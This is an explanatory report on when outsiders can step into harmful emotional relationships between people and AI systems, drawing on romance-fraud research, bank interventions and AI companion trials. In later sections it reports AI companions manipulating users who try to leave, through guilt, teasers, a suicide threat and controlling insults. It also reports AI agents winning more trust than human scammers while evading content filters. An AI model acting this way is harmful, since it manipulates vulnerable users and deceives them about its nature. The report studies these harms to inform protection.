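# When and how outsiders should step into harmful emotional relationships between people and AI systems: lessons from romance fraud

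## What are romance fraud, AI companions and third-party intervention?

A relationship can harm someone who values it. Relatives, friends, a bank clerk or a doctor may notice the harm when the person in the relationship does not see it, or sees it but does not want help. Banks and police know this problem from romance fraud, in which a criminal pretends to offer love or friendship to get money. A similar problem now arises with AI systems, which millions of people use as confidants, friends or partners. Most of these users seem unharmed, but some are harmed, and then outsiders have to decide whether to step in.

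AI relationships can look different to the people in them than to outsiders. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports that 59% of US adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes agreed that "AI gives me the support I need". In a Pew Research Center survey of the general public, 39% thought chatbots mostly hurt people who turn to them out of loneliness, while 19% thought they mostly help, as Becker's Behavioral Health reported in *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*. Both surveys measured opinions about chatbots rather than their actual effects.

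### Romance fraud

Romance fraud means deceiving someone into believing they are in a genuine relationship in order to take their money. The fraudster typically spends weeks or months winning the victim's trust before asking for large sums. In romance baiting, the fraudster uses the relationship to draw the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Much of the literature calls this "pig butchering", a name that *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) avoids as dehumanising.

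Victims reported losing $929 million to confidence and romance fraud in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The true sum is almost certainly higher. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults about scams of every kind, found that 79% of victims had told at least one organisation, most often a bank, but only 13% had told federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

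Romance fraud is a form of authorised push payment (APP) fraud when the victim pays by bank transfer, because the victim makes the transfer personally and the bank receives a genuine instruction. British victims lost £316 million to APP fraud of all kinds in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). When a thief uses a stolen card, the customer and the bank both want to stop the payment, but in APP fraud the customer wants it to go through and may lie to make that happen.

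The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, reviewed romance fraud cases at six banks and payment firms. It reported in *Banks need to help 'break the spell' of romance scams* that in 42% of the cases the victim did not give the true reason for a payment when asked. Six firms are too few to give a national rate. In some cases, though, the customer hid very little. One victim told bank staff about plans to send cryptocurrency to Iraq because a "partner" in the military could supposedly accept no other method. Another made 403 payments totalling more than £72,000 over a year, and the bank missed the pattern. So an outsider may fail to stop a fraud because the victim conceals the relationship, or because nobody looks for the signs. Warning resistance is when a victim continues with a relationship or payment after a credible warning, or hides it from the person giving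 the warning.

### AI companions and emotional over-reliance

An AI companion is an AI system designed or used for a continuing emotional relationship. This includes dedicated apps such as Replika, and general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT when people use them this way. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026), for example, reserves it for systems designed primarily for companionship. The wider definition suits the question of intervention better, because a worried parent faces much the same problem whichever product their child uses.

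Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. In February 2026, 4% of US adults said they had ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The Imagining the Digital Future Center reported 27%, but it also counted people who chat with an AI for amusement or ask it about a personal decision. Pew's 4% is closer to the ordinary meaning of companionship.

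An AI agent is an AI system that can act for the user, for example by sending messages or making purchases. One system can be both companion and agent. A companion that only talks may leave no financial trace for outsiders to notice beyond a subscription, whereas an agent with access to the user's accounts could leave a trail of payments and messages.

Emotional over-reliance is dependence on an AI for emotional needs to a degree that harms the user's wellbeing, relationships or obligations. Heavy use or affection alone does not meet this definition. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, argue that no one can sensibly set a threshold for too much emotional support. They look instead for reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that erodes the user's autonomy. They also distinguish how a person relies on the AI from what happens to the person as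 a result, because outsiders easily confuse the two.

Their data show why this separation is useful. They examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. At least one behaviour linked to over-reliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and visible harm in 10.5%, so at most about one in six of the conversations with a worrying behaviour also contained visible harm. The true proportion could be quite different, because the donors were volunteers and transcripts can miss harm outside the chat. Still, an outsider who treated each such behaviour as proof of harm would probably raise many false alarms.

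### Who can step in

A third party is anyone other than the user and the AI, or the victim and the fraudster, who could step in. The AI's provider is a special case because it also runs the AI. To help, a third party needs an intervention point, which is a moment when it can both see a sign of harm and act on it. Most third parties have either a good view of the relationship or strong powers to intervene, but not both.

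| Third party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | Changes in mood, sleep, spending and company; messages, if the person shares them | Talk, keep in touch, contact a bank or doctor; little formal power over an adult |
| Clinicians | Symptoms, and whatever the patient chooses to tell them | Ask about the relationship, treat the patient, involve others in an emergency |
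| Banks | Payments, payees and the customer's stated reason | Question or delay a payment; in some places refuse it |
| Dating and social media platforms | Profiles and contact patterns, until the conversation moves elsewhere | Remove an account, warn the people it contacted |
| AI providers | The conversations, and how often and how long the user talks | Change the AI's responses, show a warning, limit or end the service |
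| Police | Reports from victims and relatives; some financial intelligence | Visit or write to the person, investigate an offender |
| Regulators | Records and figures from the firms they supervise | Set duties for firms, inspect them and penalise failures |

Interruption means delaying, questioning or blocking a payment, message or service while the relationship is still going on. A relative may know all about the relationship but be unable to stop a transfer, while a bank can hold the transfer but knows only what its customer says about the relationship. The power to interrupt also varies by country. Levi (2025), in *Human, institutional, political and technological factors involved in a public health approach*, reports that Australian banks can prohibit transfers by customers they deem vulnerable, that many British banks feel obliged to let such payments through, and that Swiss bankers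 would find it inconceivable to block a lawful transfer that a customer wanted to make.

The provider of an AI companion has by far the best view of the conversation and the most direct control over it. But it may earn money from the user's continued attachment, so there is reason to be cautious about relying on the provider alone.

Any scheme that alerts family members will occasionally alert a relative who is exploiting the person it is meant to protect. Police in England, Wales and Northern Ireland use the term fraud by abuse of position when someone such as a relative, friend or carer exploits a relationship to get at a person's money. The City of London Police counted 3,812 reports of it in 2025/26, and older and vulnerable people lost £93.8 million, according to Dementia Community's *People with dementia amongst those targeted in £93m fraud losses*.

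### Capable guardians

Routine activity theory, which the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson put forward in 1979, describes how outsiders can help prevent crime. It holds that a crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a guardian capable of preventing it, as the textbook chapter *Environmental Criminology* explains. Neighbours, friends and even cameras can be guardians, but a good guardian has to be present, capable and willing to step in, according to Simply Psychology's *Routine Activities Theory*. Later versions of the theory add handlers, who influence the offender, and place managers, such as landlords or shopkeepers, who control the setting.

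Romance fraudsters are often out of reach of law enforcement. Levi notes that most suspects in high-harm fraud live where jurisdiction is hard to exercise, and that only 0.35% of police-recorded frauds in England and Wales ended in criminal charges, on figures to March 2023. Prevention therefore falls largely to guardians, whom fraudsters try to remove. Workers in scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that they moved promising targets to encrypted apps, which isolates the targets and prevents the original platform from monitoring the conversation. Guardianship can also weaken without anyone trying to undermine it. *Cybercrime Victimization Among Young Adult Males Aged 18–20* (2026) treats the decline in parental oversight after 18 as a loss of guardianship.

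Romance fraud fits the theory less well than burglary does, because a victim may side with the offender against the guardian, while a householder is usually glad when a neighbour scares off a burglar. Levi describes victims who believe in the fraudster and resist help from bankers and police, but adds that nobody has documented how often this happens.

Routine activity theory is even harder to apply to relationships with AI, because there may be no offender. We can still ask who is present, able and willing to intervene. The provider resembles a place manager because it controls the setting, but its product is also the other party to the relationship. The theory has no obvious role that covers both.

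### Three levels of prevention

A second way to sort interventions, borrowed from public health, is by whom they reach. Primary prevention, such as an advertising campaign about scams, reaches everyone. Secondary prevention reaches people at risk. Levi's example is software that compares each payment with a customer's past spending. Tertiary prevention reaches people already being harmed, and tries to limit the damage and stop it recurring. Cross (2016), in *Using financial intelligence to target online fraud victimisation*, applies the tertiary label to Australian projects that used financial records to identify likely victims, mostly people sending money to West Africa, and then wrote to them.

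The boundary between secondary and tertiary prevention is blurred in romance fraud because the victim loses money in instalments. If the bank calls after the tenth payment, it is too late to stop the first ten but may still prevent the eleventh. For this reason, Levi argues that reducing the size of a fraud is a worthwhile aim even when no one prevented it.

The same levels can describe measures for AI companions. A notice to all users about the limits of chatbots is primary prevention. A warning that appears when a user's conversations become worrying is secondary, and contacting someone close to a user in crisis is tertiary. Nguyen and colleagues favour graduated measures of this kind, triggered by recurring and compounding patterns rather than a single message. From primary to tertiary, interventions reach fewer people but intrude more on each, so a false alarm does more harm.

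### Three cases

Harm in a relationship that involves an AI can arise in at least three ways, and an outsider's options differ accordingly.

In AI-assisted fraud, a fraudster commits ordinary romance fraud but uses an AI to write some or all of the messages. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations and found that language models were already widely used there. They then told 22 participants that they would chat with two people for a week, but one was an AI agent. The participants trusted the AI more and complied with 46% of its requests, compared with 18% of the human operators' requests. The sample was small and no one tried to take the participants' savings, so the experiment tested only whether an AI could build trust, not whether it could complete a fraud alone. Three widely used content filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations the researchers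 tested, because friendly, supportive messages look harmless individually.

AI-assisted scams still account for a small share of reported romance fraud losses. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reported from FBI data that romance scams in which the complaint mentioned AI cost victims just over $19 million in 2025, about 2% of the romance fraud total. That figure leaves out cases where the victim didn't notice or suspect AI. An outsider faces much the same situation as in other romance fraud. There is an offender, there is usually a payment to stop, and someone may be able to prove that the supposed partner does not exist.

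A product designed to reward attachment differs from romance fraud because the user generally knows that the partner is an AI, and the company wants continued use rather than a single large theft. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) cites research on companions that simulate empathy or act disappointed when the user leaves. It also notes that platforms may present a system as capable of more emotional interaction than it is. Users can therefore still be deceived about what the AI can do, even if they know it is an AI. Exposing a false identity will achieve little, but changing the product might achieve more. The provider can make that change, and a regulator can require it.

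Harm can also develop without anyone intending or designing it. Lindahl (2026), in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, reports that many people who start using a general-purpose chatbot for other tasks turn to it for emotional support within days, some unintentionally. Attachment then grows gradually and in private. The Carnegie Mellon researchers Lindahl describes have so little access to such conversations that they are studying court documents from cases of alleged harm. A relative is likely to see even less. The provider may be willing to help, since it did not set out to exploit the user, but someone first has to recognise that a long series of individually harmless exchanges has become a problem.

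In practice, it is hard to distinguish attachment by design from unintended harm. *INTIMA* (2025), a set of 368 test prompts for companion-like behaviour, starts from the premise that AI systems, including those not built for relationships, often implicitly encourage emotional attachment. A company's internal records might show whether it intended that effect, but family members and clinicians do not normally see them.

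## How does trust grow in a romance fraud, and when can the victim be reached?

A romance fraudster wants money from the start and builds the relationship to get it. *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (Whitty, 2013), the most widely used account of how this works, divides the fraud into seven stages.

Monica Whitty built the model from interviews with 20 people, all but one living in the UK. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000, and the other four had lost no money but still felt victimised. The false relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years, and some had ended years before the interview. One interviewee, whom Whitty calls Pam, believed she was in a relationship with a man about to leave the air force.

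### From the ideal profile to the first payment

The first stage is the victim's wish for a partner. Everyone Whitty interviewed had hoped to find an ideal partner online, but most people on dating sites hope for the same thing, so this stage does little to predict who will fall victim.

In the second stage, the victim finds a profile that seems ideal. Fake male profiles often described widowed professionals or soldiers with a child, and fake female profiles often described students or nurses with little money. Pam found her man "absolutely charming". He named a military base she knew and mentioned a son studying medicine in London, and the story seemed feasible to her.

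Grooming, the third stage, takes up most of the time. Whitty borrows the word from research on how sex offenders win a child's trust. Online daters usually try to meet within weeks, but the fraudster claims to be abroad, which explains why the couple can't meet and allows weeks or months of conversation. Morning and evening chats become a routine, and victims disclose secrets they have never told anyone. Whitty draws on Joseph Walther's idea of a "hyperpersonal" relationship, one that becomes more intimate online than it would face to face because each person chooses what to show and idealises what the other shows. Pam's partner asked about her childhood nightmares and promised to cook for her, when boyfriends had only ever cooked for her at barbecues.

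The length of the grooming seems to matter more than whether the victim has heard of such scams. One man broke off contact after two weeks when a supposed partner on a business trip to Nigeria asked for money. It emerged in the interview that another fraudster, who claimed to live in Romania, was also deceiving him. This second fraudster had waited over a year before asking for money, and the man thought the relationship was genuine.

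Whitty calls the fourth stage the sting. Most fraudsters in her sample first asked for a gift or a small sum and then for more, relying on people's tendency to stay consistent with what they have already agreed to. Others went straight to a crisis. Fiona's supposed partner had talked of marrying her and moving to France. After about a month, she received a message begging for help, and she handed over more than £90,000 over a weekend.

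Before Pam sent the money, she and the fraudster broke up. She protested that he couldn't just switch her off, and they made up. He was due to land in the UK the day after the payment was confirmed, in a wheelchair, to collect a medal. Pam had already told people about the cocktail party that was to follow. She dressed up and spent £50 getting to the airport, but nobody arrived.

### After the first payment

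Whitty's account of Pam ends at the airport, so examples of the later stages have to come from other victims. In the fifth stage, the fraud continues through new crises or through small requests that may go on for years. If the victim refuses, the fraudster may ask for something extreme and then settle for less. For example, a fraudster asked Fred for about £2,000 for an airfare, and Fred sent half.

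Disappointments like Pam's can keep the victim paying. Whitty compares them to a near miss on a slot machine, which makes the gambler want another go. Three of the women she interviewed travelled to Ghana to sign papers for money they had been promised, and armed men held them there for days. They came home still believing the story and went on paying until police told them it was a fraud.

The sixth stage, sexual abuse, occurred in only a few cases. When victims had no money left, fraudsters persuaded them to perform sexual acts on a webcam and sometimes used the recording for blackmail.

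The seventh stage is repeat victimisation. Most of the victims police had told about the fraud went back to the same fraudster or became involved with a new one. Some fraudsters posed as police officers who could recover the lost money for a fee. Others confessed to the fraud but said they had fallen in love with the victim.

*The Online dating romance scam* (Whitty and Buchanan, 2015) describes a confession of this kind from the same set of interviews. Vera's fraudster admitted he had lied about who he was, and she bought him a webcam so she could see him. The Serious Organised Crime Agency (SOCA), then Britain's national police body for such crimes, had told her to stop talking to him. She first said that she wanted her money back, then that she wanted to catch him, and finally that he said he loved her and that she would be alone again without him. When she later spoke to the researchers,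 she believed he loved her, and she was planning to send him more money.

### When doubts arise

The trust levels in the table below are estimates based on what victims told Whitty, because she did not measure trust. The last column adds what each outsider could normally notice.

| Stage | Trust in the fraudster | Doubts | Who could notice, and what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish for a partner | None yet | General caution about online dating | Friends: a new interest in dating, which is no sign of harm |
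| Ideal profile | Hopeful | Few; even a large age gap rarely seemed odd | Dating site: stolen photographs, a quick request to talk elsewhere |
| Grooming | Rises until most victims are in love | Why the couple can't meet yet | Family: hours online every day, less interest in other people |
| The sting | High, but under its first test | Why someone so successful needs money | Bank or money transfer firm: an unusual payment to a new recipient |
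| Continuation | Still high, mixed with anxiety | Odd details, missed meetings, friends' warnings | Bank: repeated payments. Friends: requests for loans, a visitor who never comes |
| Sexual abuse | Enough to comply | Judy, another victim, kept asking whether anyone else was watching | Almost nobody, unless the victim tells someone |
| Repeat victimisation | Broken, then partly rebuilt | The victim has heard the truth but struggles to believe it | Police: continued contact. Bank: payments that start again |

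Trust rises unevenly through these stages. Doubts seem to be strongest when the fraudster asks for something or makes a promise the victim can check, and a victim is probably easiest to reach at those moments. When Mark began to question the story he was told, the fraudster became aggressive and accused him of not caring, and Mark left without losing any money. When other victims resisted, the fraudster went back to grooming them until they were ready to pay, so the opportunity to reach them may be short.

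A missed meeting is another such moment. Anyone who had heard about Pam's cocktail party could have asked the next day how it went. By then she and her friends would have agreed at least that he hadn't come. We can't know whether that conversation would have changed her mind.

Fraudsters are good at explaining doubts away. When one victim wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, the fraudster added a Nigerian ambassador to the story. Whitty uses cognitive dissonance to explain why victims set their doubts aside. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by dismissing one of them. Most of the people she interviewed said they had dismissed a warning from a friend or relative.

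Outsiders can be deceived too. A friend of Ann's was sceptical until a huge box of flowers arrived, with chocolates and a teddy bear. The friend then said she could no longer deny that the man was genuine, and Ann started sending money at that point.

### How far to trust the stages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking back. Most of them knew by then that the relationship was a fraud, and knowing that can change how they interpret their memories. A request for a small gift might have felt ordinary at the time but look like a test afterwards. Interviews can establish what happened and in roughly what order, especially if messages and bank records support them. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly trust grew or when the first doubt appeared.

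Whitty's interviews also leave out many people. She found her interviewees through SOCA and through an earlier survey whose respondents volunteered. Such a sample is unlikely to include people who stopped replying to a fraudster after two messages, or victims who never discovered the fraud. We therefore can't use the model to estimate what share of targets move from one stage to the next, or how many drop out when a friend speaks up.

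Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues (2023) reviewed 26 empirical studies in *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* and found that Whitty's model dominated the field. Whitty wrote or co-wrote nine of them. The reviewers associate the model with a wider programme of surveys and victims' reports, but the seven stages come from the 20 interviews. Whitty's earlier version, in *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam*, had five stages and also used posts from a support group and an interview with a SOCA officer.

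They object mainly that the model closely resembles older advance fee fraud, in which victims pay a small sum to obtain a much larger one, yet leaves out the work of the mostly West African scholars who had studied that fraud. They argue that this work could have added insight into fraudsters' motives and methods. They also think the model concentrates on the psychology of individual victims, neglects the social conditions behind the fraud and needs more detailed cases. For anyone planning an intervention, the biggest gap is probably the lack of evidence from offenders. Only two of the 26 studies engaged with offenders directly and in depth, so most claims in the literature about offenders' plans are inferences.

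Another criticism is that real frauds don't follow a fixed order. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025), in *Love as Bait*, compared ten models of romance fraud and found that most assume a fixed order. The criticism is only partly fair to Whitty, whose model already returns the fraudster to grooming when a victim resists. Their own model draws on 50 studies and has nine scenes, which they treat as options rather than required steps. The frauds in those studies lasted from a few days to eight years.

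Romance baiting may need a separate model. The victims Whitty studied mostly wanted the relationship rather than a profit. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı et al., 2026) proposes a model of romance baiting in which scammers also exploit the victim's desire for self-growth.

Measuring trust while it is growing would be better. Gressel and colleagues came closer to this by using established trust scales in their week-long experiment with human and AI chat partners, but a week of friendly conversation covers only the beginning of grooming.

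### Secrecy, isolation and control

Messages sent during the fraud don't depend on victims' memories. *The Language of Romance Crimes* (Carter, 2024) analyses 71 extracts from 30 cases. One couple exchanged more than 88,000 messages in eleven months, or over 260 a day. Carter chose the extracts as representative moments from victims willing to share them, so they show how fraudsters work but not how common each tactic is.

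The messages suggest that fraudsters prepare their excuses long before they need them. "James" wrote early on that he was new to internet dating and preferred to keep to email until they met. That sounds like ordinary caution, but it also gave him a reason to refuse a meeting later. "Dan" said he had caught his fiancée cheating three weeks before their wedding. Carter argues that a story like this can later justify wanting to know where the victim is, or asking for money as a sign of trust. When Julie suggested taking things slowly, "Peter" agreed and added that he hoped she wouldn't hurt his feelings, which made her responsible for them.

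Fraudsters also talked about fraud. Dan claimed that an online date had once defrauded him, and he warned the victim to be careful. A victim who has discussed scams with the fraudster may feel they have already ruled out a scam.

Carter also describes how fraudsters can disguise a request for money as a short-term loan, an investment or a joint project. Sometimes the fraudster describes a problem and waits for the victim to offer to pay, which the victim regards as a free decision. If a relative then asks "Has he asked you for money?", the victim may honestly answer no. Asking whether the victim has sent any money might be more useful.

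In an earlier study of a single case, Carter (2021) found that the fraudster presented his demands as part of a story about health and urged the victim to keep quiet for the sake of the relationship and her own happiness. Carter likens these tactics to coercive control, a pattern in which one partner dominates another by, for example, isolating and monitoring them.

Cross, Dragiewicz and Richards (2018), in *Understanding Romance Fraud*, reached a similar view from interviews with 21 Australian victims. They compared the victims' accounts with nine types of psychological abuse from domestic violence research and found eight of them, including isolation, degradation, withdrawal of affection and love that depended on obedience. Sixteen of the 21 described such abuse, according to Business Report's *The abuse tactics fraudsters use to break hearts* (2018). The interviewers hadn't asked about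 it directly, so the true number could be higher.

Whitty's model mainly explains why victims want to stay, while the comparison with domestic abuse helps explain why they stay even when the relationship makes them miserable. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found reports of fraudsters who demanded constant availability, made victims account for their time, went silent to frighten them or threatened self-harm. Isolation also removes the people most likely to object, so a relative who breaks off contact in frustration makes the fraudster's work easier.

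The comparison has limits. Leaving a fraudster is usually less dangerous than leaving a violent partner, because most fraudsters are far away and share no home or children with the victim. But relatives can see how a violent partner behaves at a family dinner, while in romance fraud they usually have only the victim's description of the partner.

### How the relationship ends

Cross (2023), in *I knew it was a scam*, studied 1,015 reports made between July 2018 and July 2019 to Scamwatch, an Australian reporting service, by people who had lost money. Cross identified five triggers that led victims to recognise the fraud: another request for money, something odd in the messages, a check that failed, something the fraudster did, and being told by a third party. Everyone in the sample had recognised and reported the fraud, so the study can't show how often each trigger fails.

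Lazarus and colleagues describe a study of 2,671 reports by Cross and Rebecca Layt, in which people who suspected a false identity mostly searched online. Many also ran a reverse image search, which can reveal that a photograph belongs to someone else. But checks can also falsely reassure people. Some of the victims Whitty studied asked for proof and received fake boarding passes and official-looking letters.

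In most of Whitty's cases that ended with the victim learning the truth, the police broke the news. That share is probably higher than in romance fraud generally, because she recruited some interviewees through SOCA. Even a police visit may not convince the victim at first. When officers came to Judy's door, she thought they had the wrong person.

The contact doesn't necessarily end when the victim runs out of money. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan describe a "squeeze", in which the fraudster turns to blackmail or threats once the victim can't or won't pay. Some fraudsters disappear, and others sell the victim's details to other criminals. The victim may therefore still be at risk from someone else after a fraudster suddenly goes silent.

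### Grief for someone who did not exist

When the fraud ends, victims lose their money and a partner at once, which Whitty and Buchanan call a "double hit". They write in the abstract that most victims minded losing the relationship more, but in one passage of the results that only some did. They interviewed 20 people and warn against counting, so the exact share matters little. It is more telling that people who had lost no money were also devastated. Two participants said they would pay to continue the relationship even though they knew it was false.

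Victims had lost someone who seemed to accept them completely, and many found that no real partner could compare. Harvey described the relationship as therapeutic and said he didn't care too much about the money.

They also struggled to connect the criminal with the person they had loved. Paul knew he had probably been writing to a man, but he missed "the person that has been created". Lucy couldn't imagine a criminal writing such kind messages and wondered whether someone else had taken over the account. Rose had kept pictures of her supposed partner in her house for a year. She tracked down the real man in the photographs and sent him romantic emails, but he wasn't interested.

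This is one reason proof of the fraud may not be enough to protect the victim. Whitty and Buchanan found that denial left people open to a second round of the same fraud, and some tried to bargain their way back into the relationship. An outsider could therefore also help in the weeks after the discovery, when the victim may at least know that something is wrong.

Few of the victims got that help. Relatives were often angry about the money, and counsellors who had never heard of the crime said they could do little to help. Victims whom SOCA had identified generally found the officers kind, and some fell in love with an officer. The police mostly dismissed victims who came to them on their own. One woman had cut off a close friend who lived nearby for calling the relationship a scam. When she learned that her friend had been right, she was too ashamed to tell her.

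## Does a relationship with an AI follow the same course?

A romance fraudster copies ordinary courtship, so attachment to an AI might well develop in a similar way. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research in which relationships with AI companions seemed to follow the familiar stages of close human relationships, with emotional reliance gradually deepening. Growing reliance alone is no reason to step in, because healthy relationships deepen too. An outsider needs to know whether the user still gets anything good from the relationship and what happens when the user tries to leave.

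### How it starts

Many people who become attached to an AI weren't looking for a partner. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit community of that name with more than 27,000 members. About 10% of the posts described a relationship that began unintentionally, most often while the person was using an AI for work or another practical task. Another 6.5% described a deliberate search for a companion, and the rest didn't say how the relationship began. One member had opened a ChatGPT account "to see what all the fuss was about", then started adding emoji and terms of endearment, and later gave the chatbot a name.

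The fraud victims Whitty interviewed were looking for a partner, so a dating site is a natural place to warn people like them. Someone who opens a chatbot to draft an email has no reason to expect advice about falling in love with it, and their family has no reason to watch for signs of attachment.

*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions to find out why people confide in chatbots rather than in other people. The attractions included constant availability, anonymity, a lack of judgement and not burdening the listener. Friends can offer some of these, but they are rarely available at all hours.

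### Four weeks with a chatbot

In posts and interviews, people usually look back on an existing relationship. Two large trials instead followed participants from their first conversation with an assigned chatbot.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The team randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and also to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Participants received $100 for completing the study, according to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), so the trial can't show who would have kept talking without payment.

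Participants were slightly less lonely after the four weeks, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the season. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it than others who had started at the same level. The link was strongest for dependence. But the researchers didn't randomise how long people talked, and someone having a bad month might talk more. Most participants also used the chatbot little. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes.

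People randomly assigned to type ended up more dependent than those who used either voice for the same amount of time, although this advantage of voice faded with heavier use. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. The trial therefore gives little support to parents who worry more about a warm voice than about typing, or more about intimate conversations than about homework help.

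The second trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship. The researchers worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They created five versions of the same model using a steering vector, a pattern added to a model's internal activity to strengthen a behaviour or subtracted to weaken it. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, simulated emotion and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version each for a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation.

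At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Feelings of being understood also declined in every group. Yet participants grew sadder each week about their conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, which also made them more interested in future AI companionship. Research on addiction distinguishes between liking something and wanting it, and here wanting seemed to grow while liking declined.

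Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may partly reflect the approaching end rather than a steadily growing attachment. When the study finished, 44% chose to say goodbye to the AI, although doing so took extra time. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had a single conversation, but the researchers hadn't randomised people between the two groups.

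Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. This group included users of the cold, relationship-avoiding versions, and some people would fit the pattern by chance. The design itself had a smaller effect. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a relationship-seeking version rather than a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional topics.

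Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking version of the AI, and that the most intense version put people off. They estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was closer to that moderate version than to any other they tested. People may therefore become more attached to an ordinary assistant than to a companion that declares its love in the first conversation.

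Romance fraud victims usually describe trust that rose for months, whereas the average participant here enjoyed the warm versions less as time went on. A relative may therefore be able to raise the subject by asking "Are you still enjoying it?", which accuses nobody and which a user might honestly answer with a no. But the conversations were short, assigned and limited to four weeks, so they don't show whether the same decline happens in relationships people choose for themselves. Almost 30% of the Reddit posts described relationships that had lasted more than six months.

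### What users gain

AI companions can make people feel better, at least for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports experiments in which companion chatbots relieved loneliness. People who were lonelier beforehand felt less lonely after using the chatbots.

The UK trial's finding of no benefit to psychological or social health after a month could be consistent with this, because Kirk and colleagues also found that relationship-seeking AI lifted people's mood straight after a conversation, and that the lift shrank over the month. Participants who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once, which looks more like a missed benefit than a direct harm.

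The Reddit posts are more positive. About 25% described a clear net benefit to the person's life, 3% a clear net harm and 2% a mixture, and the rest gave no clear indication. Reduced loneliness appeared in 12% of posts and emotional dependency in 9.5%. Nearly 5% described some confusion about reality, and 1.7% mentioned suicidal thoughts. One member with borderline personality disorder found human conversation exhausting because every glance seemed like a judgement. Talking to an AI left this person with more energy for human friends. Another member said an AI companion had helped them drink less.

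These percentages describe popular posts in a community that supports such relationships, where people who gave up their companions in disgust are unlikely to be found. The classification is also uncertain, because a second language model's results matched the first's only moderately. Still, the accounts strongly suggest that the users gained something. Relatives who call the whole relationship harmful may be contradicting something the user has experienced.

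### When the user tries to leave

Some companion apps try to manipulate users into staying when they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four rounds of messages and then said goodbye. In 37% of cases the app's reply used one of six manipulative tactics. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. Others hinted at something interesting, such as a selfie the companion had just taken, or described the companion physically holding the user back. The conversations were too short for these replies to have depended on a deep relationship.

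De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 3,300 US adults in controlled chats. Manipulative replies increased activity after people said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. The tactics also made them more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a company that relies on these tactics may prolong chats briefly but lose customers.

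Attached users may face this pressure most often. In three sets of chatbot conversations, 11.5% to 23% included a goodbye, but the share could exceed half among the longest conversations.

Longer relationships can produce stronger pressure. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* draws on interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman decided to delete her companion after finishing an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again several years later for the study, the companion first told her it had missed her. Another woman wanted to leave a companion that had insulted her and told her to change her dress before a party. The companion replied that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a real person, but the message frightened her so much that she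 is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* attributes such behaviour to products that hold on to their users for profit. The pattern across different apps makes that plausible, but the researchers saw users' chats rather than the companies' instructions to their models. The companion that threatened suicide was created by another user and based on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come from the role rather than a plan to keep a customer. The cause would matter little to a friend trying to help the woman who received the threat that evening, but it matters to a regulator deciding what the company should change.

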